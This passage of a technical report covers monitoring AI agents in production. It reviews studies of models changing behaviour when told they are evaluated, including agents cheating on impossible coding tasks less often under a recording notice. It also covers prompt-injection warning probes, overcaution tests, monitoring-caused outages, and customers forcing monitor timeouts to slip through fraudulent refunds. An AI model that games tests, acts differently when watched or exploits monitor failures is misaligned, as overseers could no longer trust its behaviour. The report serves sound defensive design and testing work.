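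*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) came closer to testing monitoring. It used a notice telling the model that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review its answer, and that they would compare the answer with behaviour in deployment. On prompts about alignment, the full notice raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate by 5.4 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 6.7, with no clear change in four other models. The sentence about reviewers had no detectable effect on its own. Across a broader mix of prompts, the effect of the full notice was close to zero.

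Subtler signs of a test can also change a model's behaviour, though perhaps not much. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that a scratchpad tag common in alignment tests had only a small effect.

Operators can't rule out an effect by searching transcripts for remarks about being watched. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the activations of six open models to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. The only reliable check is to compare what the agent does with and without the text.

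There is little direct evidence on routine production monitoring. The three coding experiments come closest, because their notices described recording or review, but all three ran in sandboxes and focused on impossible tasks. Two of them share a lead author and a set of tasks. Only Ghosh also measured success on solvable tasks, and 30 tasks are far too few to detect a drop of two percentage points. None measured excess caution in ordinary service, such as an agent that keeps asking customers to confirm what they have already said. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports no test of whether the company's misalignment monitoring changes the model's behaviour.

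### When a monitor's warning enters the conversation

A warning is more specific than a general notice, and it arrives while the agent is working. Besides the action classifier, Claude Code's auto mode has a probe that scans the results of the agent's tools, such as web pages, files and command output. If some text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, then before the agent reads the result, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

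Auto mode also adds warnings when one agent delegates work to another. The classifier reviews everything the second agent did, and if it finds a problem, it puts a security warning in front of the results instead of discarding them.

False warnings could make an agent too cautious. Suppose the shop's returns page tells customers to "ignore the instructions on the packing slip". A probe might mistake this for an attack and warn the agent, which might then distrust the correct refund policy on the same page. Anthropic published error rates for the action classifier, but no figure for how the probe's warnings affect harmless tasks.

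An operator who adds such warnings should therefore measure how often false ones occur and how much they reduce task success. If 0.5% of harmless tool results trigger a warning and a task involves 100 results, about 39% of tasks will contain at least one false warning. If success on those tasks drops from 80% to 70%, overall success falls by about four percentage points. A request like order 1182, with two tool results, would have only a 1% chance of containing a false warning, and the same drop would reduce overall success by 0.1 points.

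Waiting for false warnings to occur naturally makes the test slow, because detecting the four-point fall would take about 1,700 tasks with the probe's warnings and 1,700 without. If the operator instead inserts a warning next to a harmless result in every task of one group, detecting the full ten-point fall takes about 290 tasks per group. The operator can then combine the measured fall with the rate of false warnings in real traffic.

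A similar test works for denials, but a denial also blocks an action, so the result combines the effect of its text with the effect of the block. The test should continue to the end of the task, because an agent that recovers from a false denial may still be overcautious afterwards.

Research reviewed by Ghosh found that training a model against a monitor's verdicts can make those verdicts less reliable.

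### A paired test for the shop's agent

The overhead budget earlier in the report limits the loss of task success to one percentage point. To check this, the operator can run the same tasks with and without the text that monitoring adds:

1. Collect tasks from real conversations in which the right outcome is known. Include refunds the agent should make as well as refunds it should refuse, or an agent that refuses everything will look safe.
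2. Run each task once without the monitoring text and once with the exact wording planned for production. Use a fresh copy of the shop's database for every run, and randomise which version runs first.
3. Keep the monitor running in both versions, so that they differ only in what the model reads and not in the load on the servers.
4. Add a third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as the location of the warehouse. If it changes the results as much as the notice does, the content of the notice probably isn't the cause.
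5. Remove the monitoring text from the transcripts and shuffle them before grading, so that the graders don't know which version they are looking at.

A general notice should be in the prompt from the start. In the first of Ghosh's studies, 16 of 55 cheats were in the agent's first attempt at the code, before it had run any tests, so a notice added after that attempt could not have affected them.

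The test environment should look like the real service. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between signs of a test in the task and signs in the environment, such as unrealistic tool responses. If every customer is called "Test User", the agent may behave in both versions as if it were being tested, which could hide the effect of the notice.

Where possible, software should grade outcomes, for example by checking whether the right amount reached the right account. Other outcomes, such as needless refusals and unnecessary questions, need a person or a language model to judge them. The choice of judge can change the result. Nayan and colleagues found one significant effect in 140 comparisons when they used a keyword search, but 21 when they used a language model. An operator should have people check a sample of the automated grades from each version.

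A model's style can change without its quality changing. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents, in which vocabulary and message length shifted with the description of who was observing. The study did not measure whether the agents did a task better or worse. The shop should record reply length, since longer replies take more time and money, but judge the notice mainly by task success. It should also log which model answered, in case a safety check switched models during the test.

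### How many tasks the test needs

Small changes in success need surprisingly large samples. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks without the notice and 78% with it. If the two groups contain different, independent tasks, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these rates,

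n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

so the whole test takes about 13,000 runs.

Running the same tasks in both versions can reduce this number a great deal. Some tasks are easy and succeed either way, while others fail either way, and neither kind reveals anything about the notice. Only the tasks whose outcome changes matter. If b is the share of tasks that succeed only without the notice and c the share that succeed only with it, the fall in success is b − c, and the number of tasks is roughly

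n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

For a two-point fall, this gives:

| Tasks whose outcome changes (b + c) | Tasks needed, each run twice |
|---|---|
| 33% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 800 |

The first row shows the case where two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of two different tasks, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. In the third row, 6% of tasks succeed only without the notice and 4% succeed only with it, and the test takes 4,000 runs instead of 13,000.

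Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some outcomes will change even if the notice has no effect. To estimate how many, the operator can first run 200 tasks twice without the notice. If 20 of them have different outcomes in the two runs, the third row is a reasonable guide.

The usual analysis for such pairs is McNemar's test, which ignores the unchanged tasks and checks whether the others split evenly between the two directions. In Ghosh's experiment, 16 tasks changed from cheating to no cheating with the recording notice, and none changed the other way. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all 16 changing this way would be 1 in 65,536. So 60 tasks were plenty to detect the effect on cheating, while 30 solvable tasks provided little evidence about ordinary work.

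Repeating a few tasks many times can't replace testing a varied set. In Burnat and Davidson's pilot, 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful answers were responses to a single request. Running 100 tasks 20 times each can therefore be much less informative than running 2,000 different tasks once each, and the analysis has to treat runs of the same task as a group.

Checking the shop's one-point limit takes a larger test than detecting a two-point fall. Detecting a one-point fall takes about 7,850 paired tasks if 10% of outcomes change, or about 25,600 tasks per group without pairing. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, which is small enough to catch a serious problem but too large to show that the notice stays within the limit. An operator who can't run a larger test could leave the notice out of the prompt, state the refund rules clearly and let the monitor work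 from the logs.

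## Rolling out monitoring and planning for its failure

Tests on a few servers can't show what a monitoring tool will do once it runs on all of them. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new telemetry service across its whole fleet in about half an hour. ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora then failed or slowed badly, and full recovery took more than four hours. OpenAI describes the outage in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

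### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and each machine is a node. The control plane administers the cluster, for example by deciding which program runs on which node, and it receives instructions from engineers and programs through its API servers. The data plane consists of the nodes that run the services themselves, such as the inference engines that process customers' requests.

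As part of an effort to make its services more reliable, OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service to collect detailed metrics about the control plane. But the service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Thousands of nodes did this at once, which took down the control plane in most of the large clusters.

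| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | The telemetry service works as expected in a staging (test) cluster |
| 2:23 pm, 11 December | Engineers merge the change, which starts the rollout pipeline |
| 2:51–3:20 pm | The pipeline applies the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers notice the first problems; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
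| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and Sora recover fully |
| 7:38 pm | The last clusters and the API recover fully |

Engineers found the cause three minutes after the first alert, but the last cluster took another four hours and 22 minutes to recover.

### Load that grows with the square of the cluster

OpenAI doesn't specify which request caused the overload. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes a typical one, based on experience at the hosting company Render. A telemetry program on each node often starts by querying the API server for the pods (running units of software) on that node. The database behind the API server has no index by node, so unless the request allows a cached answer, the server has to read the records of all pods in the cluster and discard those on other nodes.

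If a cluster has n nodes with p pods each, one such request reads p × n records. When all n nodes send one, the API servers read

n × (p × n) = p × n²

records. Suppose there are 10 pods per node, every node repeats its request once a minute, and the API servers can read a million records a second:

| Nodes | Records read per minute | API server time needed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 0.025 s |
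| 500 | 2.5 million | 2.5 s |
| 2,000 | 40 million | 40 s |
| 5,000 | 250 million | 250 s |

At about 2,450 nodes, the requests take up the full 60 seconds. In a larger cluster, the API servers fall further behind every minute. A staging cluster of 50 nodes would use only 0.04% of their capacity, so a test there would probably not reveal the problem.

OpenAI had also checked processor and memory use in all its clusters before the release, because it worried mainly that the telemetry service would take resources from running programs. But the service added load to the API servers, and OpenAI had not assessed that load.

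### Twenty minutes of cached addresses

The data plane should be able to keep working for a while without the control plane. At OpenAI, many services could not, because they used DNS to find each other. DNS translates a service's name into a network address, and in these clusters it depended on the control plane.

Each node kept a cache of recent DNS records, so services could still reach each other at first. As the records expired over the next 20 minutes, services began to fail. The alerts came 22 minutes into the 29-minute rollout. If the pipeline worked at an even pace, it had changed about three-quarters of the clusters by then. The empty caches also made recovery harder, because the nodes sent many more lookups to the DNS servers, which put further load on the control plane.

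Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's explanation. DNS servers in Kubernetes can usually answer from their own memory while the API servers are down, but they need an API server when they start. Render learned this in January 2022, when its engineers rebooted overloaded control plane machines that also hosted the DNS servers. The DNS servers couldn't start again, and requests to services that had been running normally began to fail. Based on OpenAI's account, Mauskop guesses that OpenAI also hosted its DNS servers on control plane machines, which is a common default.

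Render then moved its DNS servers to the data plane. In May 2024, a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once, but the data plane kept running. Although the two companies' clusters surely differ in other ways, the comparison suggests that separating DNS from the control plane can greatly reduce the harm from the same mistake.

### Locked out of the fix

OpenAI's engineers had to remove the telemetry service to end the overload, but the command to remove it had to go through the API servers, which were too busy to handle it. To regain access, the engineers simultaneously made clusters smaller to reduce the number of requests, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces to stop new requests, and added API server capacity. OpenAI doesn't report how much each measure contributed.

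Some clusters stayed degraded even after engineers had regained control, because many services were trying to download what they needed at once and hit resource limits.

OpenAI promised five remedies:

1. Release infrastructure changes in phases, and monitor the control plane as well as the services.
2. Test how long the data plane survives without the control plane, and release bad changes on purpose to check that its systems detect and reverse them.
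3. Set up emergency access to the API servers that works in any circumstances.
4. Reduce the data plane's dependence on the control plane.
5. Speed up recovery with better caching, with limits on how fast services can request the resources they need at startup, and with regular drills in which engineers replace a whole cluster.

### A rollout procedure for monitoring tools

These remedies suggest a procedure for any new monitoring tool. The numbers below continue the 5,000-node example.

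1. Test at the largest size in use. If that is too expensive, measure the load on shared services at several smaller sizes. Going from 50 to 100 nodes would raise the load from 25,000 to 100,000 records a minute. Load that quadruples when the cluster doubles is a clear warning, and the same rule predicts 250 million records at 5,000 nodes. The test should also include a high error rate, since failures can trigger far more monitoring work, as Cloudflare's error reports did.

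2. Release in stages, and wait at each stage for longer than the longest cache lifetime. With a 20-minute DNS cache, an hour is a reasonable wait. One of the largest clusters should be in the first stage, because a first stage made up of small clusters could have gone perfectly at OpenAI. Four stages with an hour between them would take just over three hours instead of 29 minutes. Other things expire too, such as login credentials, and some of them last much longer than DNS records.

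3. Limit request rates. If 5,000 nodes start the tool together, they may all send their requests in the same second. Spreading the requests randomly over a minute reduces this to about 83 a second, but the total work stays the same, so the API servers would still need 250 seconds per minute. If each node asked only once every ten minutes, the work would take up 42% of their capacity. The API servers should also limit how much any one tool can request, and reserve some capacity for administrators.

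4. Monitor the services that all nodes share, such as the API servers, DNS, databases and the log store. The rollout should stop automatically if one of them slows down. At OpenAI, the rollout continued for seven minutes after the first alerts. Render now also checks for expensive requests from unexpected sources.

5. Keep an off switch that doesn't depend on the system under load. For example, the telemetry program could stop by itself unless it receives a new permission every ten minutes. If an overload blocks the permission, the tool stops and the load falls. Engineers should try the switch on a test cluster that they have deliberately overloaded.

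The self-stopping design suits telemetry. It would be dangerous for a monitor that approves refunds, unless refunds stop as well.

### When a health check removes a working server

A health check can cause an outage without adding much load, because the hosting platform acts on its result. Kubernetes, for example, stops sending traffic to a server that fails a readiness probe until it passes again, and restarts a server that fails a liveness probe. Its documentation recommends liveness probes for programs that can only recover through a restart.

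In an example configuration from llm-d, a project for running language models on Kubernetes, the liveness probe runs every 10 seconds, waits up to 5 seconds for a reply and restarts the server after three failures. A server that stops responding would therefore restart after 25 to 35 seconds. A restart helps if the server has hung but does harm if it is only busy.

Suppose ten servers are each at 85% load and a health check wrongly removes one. The other nine have to take over its traffic, so their load rises to

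85% × 10 / 9 ≈ 94%

In the simple queueing model used earlier for the overhead budget, the mean response time would rise from 6.7 to 18 service times. The slower servers would then be more likely to miss their health checks. If the platform removed a second server, the remaining eight would need to run at 106% of capacity, so queues would grow and more checks would fail.

An operator can prevent this chain by limiting how many servers health checks may remove at once. To keep the remaining servers below 95% load, the platform could remove only one of the ten at 85% load, but three at 60%. If more servers than that fail their checks, the platform should keep sending traffic to those over the limit and alert an engineer.

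Such a limit also makes statistical sense. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that three or more of ten are down at once is about 1 in 9,000. When three fail a check at the same time, the more likely explanation is a fault in the check or in something the servers share, such as the network.

### AWS's load balancers in October 2025

A much larger version of this problem occurred at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, on 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the trouble began the night before, when a timing error in automated DNS software emptied the address record of a database service. Monitoring didn't cause that fault. After the database recovered, AWS's systems had a large backlog of network settings to send to newly started servers.

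AWS's network load balancers use a separate health check system, which began putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks therefore failed even though the load balancer's nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. The system repeatedly took these nodes and servers out of service when a check failed and returned them when a later check passed.

The constant switching overloaded the health check system, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in whole availability zones (separate groups of data centres). Some customers saw connection errors because the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

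AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 pm, after the underlying network problem had ended.

The failed checks also caused AWS to terminate servers that its Lambda service needed, at a time when new ones were hard to start. Lambda runs customers' small programs on demand, and AWS had to limit some of that work for several hours.

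AWS has promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. An operator who relies on automatic failover should also know how to switch it off quickly and have practised doing so.

### Restarts of busy inference servers

Inference servers are especially vulnerable to false restarts because they can be slow to respond when busy and slow to start again. *Reliable LLM Inference at Scale*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, describes this problem at Databricks, which runs models for other businesses. Its inference engines sometimes hung without reporting an error, so Databricks sent a small test request whenever no real request had finished recently, and restarted the server if the test failed.

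Under high load, the test requests sometimes waited so long that they timed out, and Kubernetes restarted healthy servers. Databricks solved this by giving test requests the highest priority in the engine's queue. False liveness failures fell from several a week to zero, and the system still detected a hung server, restarted it and recovered in under five minutes.

A high-priority test shows that the engine is running, but not how long customers wait. A server might pass every test while ordinary requests spend 30 seconds in the queue. So the operator needs separate latency alerts, and should usually respond to them by adding capacity instead of restarting the server.

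NVIDIA's *Health Checks*, the guide for its Dynamo serving software, describes another way to limit the load from health checks. Dynamo tests an endpoint only after it has been idle for 10 seconds. The test generates one token, typically takes under 100 milliseconds, and fails after 3 seconds. Busy servers aren't tested, so the tests can't slow them or time out in their queues. But according to the guide, the timer resets whenever a normal request arrives. A hung server that keeps receiving requests could therefore go untested, and the hang would be missed unless another mechanism detected it. Databricks's rule avoids this gap because it checks for completed requests.

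Even a simple health check can fail when another part of the program blocks it. In April 2026, LiteLLM reported that brief database outages had led Kubernetes to kill working copies of its gateway. The liveness check deliberately didn't use the database, but it ran on the same event loop as the code that reconnected to it. When the gateway tried to reconnect, it waited for an old database process to shut down. This froze the loop, usually for 30 to 120 seconds, so the check couldn't respond. Some customers had a full outage because of an interruption that the gateway should have survived.

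When LiteLLM reproduced the fault, the slowest health check took 10 seconds and timed out. After the company changed how the gateway ends the old process, the slowest took 53 milliseconds. For customers who couldn't upgrade, LiteLLM suggested a longer liveness timeout, such as 180 seconds. This reduces restarts, but the gateway still freezes, and a real hang goes undetected for longer.

Restarts also remove capacity for longer when a model is slow to load. Baseten, another company that hosts models, recommends allowing twice the longest startup time observed in any environment before a health check can restart a new server. If this allowance is too short, the platform kills the server while it's still loading, and the next attempt fails in the same way. If the cluster has no free GPUs, the replacement may have nowhere to run.

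### When the monitoring data disappears

Automation can also do harm when monitoring data stops arriving. On 2 February 2026, the servers that run jobs for GitHub Actions, a service for testing and releasing code, were unavailable for almost four hours. The outage also affected GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which uses the same infrastructure. GitHub (2026) attributes the outage to a loss of telemetry at its cloud provider, which led to security policies being mistakenly applied to storage accounts. The policies blocked access to data that virtual machines needed, so GitHub couldn't create or restart them.

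Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes the same mistaken policy change. GitHub doesn't explain how the missing telemetry led to it, so the exact fault is unclear. A sensible precaution is to have automation treat missing data as "unknown", because a program that reads an empty report as "no protected accounts", for example, may apply a restriction everywhere. An operator can check this by cutting off the data in a test environment and recording what the automation does.

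GitHub had a much smaller incident on 12 February. A wrong network setting made health checks fail, and GitHub's systems marked an internal service as unreachable. Some code archive downloads failed, but errors peaked at 0.03% of requests.

### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor model can also stop giving answers. The operator has to decide in advance whether work should then continue unchecked (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The right choice depends on the harm each allows, so it can differ for every check on order 1182:

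| Check | If the monitor gives no answer | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Continue, but without access to refunds | Some manipulated answers |
| Order lookup | Continue, if the gateway has confirmed the customer's login | Little, because a lookup changes nothing |
| Refund | Hold it for staff | Late refunds |
| Final answer | Use a simpler check | Some wrong answers |
| Overnight review | Wait until the monitor works again | Mistakes come to light later |

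For refunds, the shop can estimate where to draw the line. If q is the share of actions that are harmful and that a working monitor would have stopped, h the harm from each, and c the cost of holding one action, then failing closed is cheaper when

q × h > c

Suppose one refund in 1,000 is wrong and holding a refund costs the shop $1 in staff time and annoyance. Failing closed is then worthwhile for refunds above $1,000. Smaller refunds could go through while the monitor is down, and the monitor could review them later.

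This calculation no longer holds if customers can make the monitor fail. For example, if a very long message causes a timeout, people who want a fraudulent refund will learn to send long messages. If one unchecked refund in ten is then fraudulent, the threshold falls from $1,000 to $10. Monitors that defend against deliberate attacks should therefore usually fail closed.

### Timeouts and fallback monitors

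The operator also has to decide how long to wait before treating the monitor as failed. If the limit is long, a stalled monitor can stall the service. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's general rules for API requests allow up to 10 retries and a default timeout of 10 minutes per request. These limits may suit a model that is writing a long answer, but they would be far too high for the shop's monitor, which normally answers in 300 milliseconds.

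A very short timeout creates false failures. If one check in 1,000 takes longer than a second and the operator sets the timeout to one second, a task with 200 checks has an 18% chance of at least one timeout. One retry would reduce that to about 0.02% if slow checks were independent. In practice, an overloaded monitor is slow for many checks in a row, and retries can double its load, so one retry is usually enough.

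After that, the request can go to a fallback monitor, such as a smaller model or a set of fixed rules. The fallback should run on different servers, or the same fault may stop both. It should also handle a small share of normal traffic, so that the operator knows whether it works and how many false alarms it raises.

Claude Code has a fallback for its action classifier, but only at the start of a session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Claude Code switches to another model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable at the session's first check. The classifier then keeps the same model for the rest of the session, so the fallback doesn't help if that model becomes unavailable later.

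A system can also fail by returning a wrong answer. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October disruption, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and legitimate customers couldn't open or view support cases for almost three hours. A fallback should therefore also start when a monitor's verdicts make no sense, for example if it suddenly blocks everything.

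### When the API declined Claude Code's safety checks

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, so it denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict. According to Anthropic, a verdict can be missing because a separate safety check refused the classifier's own request or because Claude Code couldn't read the classifier's response. These denials don't appear in the list of recently denied actions, so they are harder to notice than ordinary ones.

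Removing the attribution block, the short text that broke prefix caches on many servers, caused a complete failure of this kind. Some users had removed it with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER=0` to make caching work. Anthropic explains that the setting also removed the block from classifier requests. These requests leave out the rest of Claude Code's system prompt, so the block was the only thing in the request body that identified them as coming from Claude Code. Whenever the API rejected the unmarked requests, every action that needed the classifier's approval failed.

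The agent could still read files and edit its project, but it couldn't run most shell commands. No dangerous action got through unchecked, but harmless work stopped too. Retrying would not have helped because every new request also lacked the block.

Version 2.1.229 fixed this for some users by keeping the block on classifier requests even when the setting is 0. The setting still removes the block on connections that go through a gateway or another company's cloud, or that use certain kinds of credentials. An operator who uses a gateway should therefore test auto mode after changing the setting, as well as checking that the cache works.

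Such a fault can waste a lot of time in a long unattended task. Anthropic's original design ended a non-interactive run after repeated denials, but in its current documentation the run continues without the denied actions. An agent that can't run its tests might keep editing code all night. The operator should set an alert for missing verdicts and stop the task if the problem persists.

Claude Code handles one kind of missing verdict differently. If a safety check blocks the classifier's review of work that one agent delegated to another, Claude Code still returns the results, with a warning that they are unreviewed and that the first agent should treat them as untrusted. This is reasonable because withholding the results wouldn't undo actions the second agent has already taken.

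An operator can check whether a monitor still works by sending it two test items every few minutes, one harmless and one dangerous. Both are needed because if the monitor fails closed, the system blocks the dangerous item even when the monitor is down, and a test using only that item appears to pass. A harmless item alone has the same weakness if the monitor fails open. The test should therefore record the monitor's verdict on each item as well as what the system did with it. The items should be fakes that can't move money or delete files if they get through.
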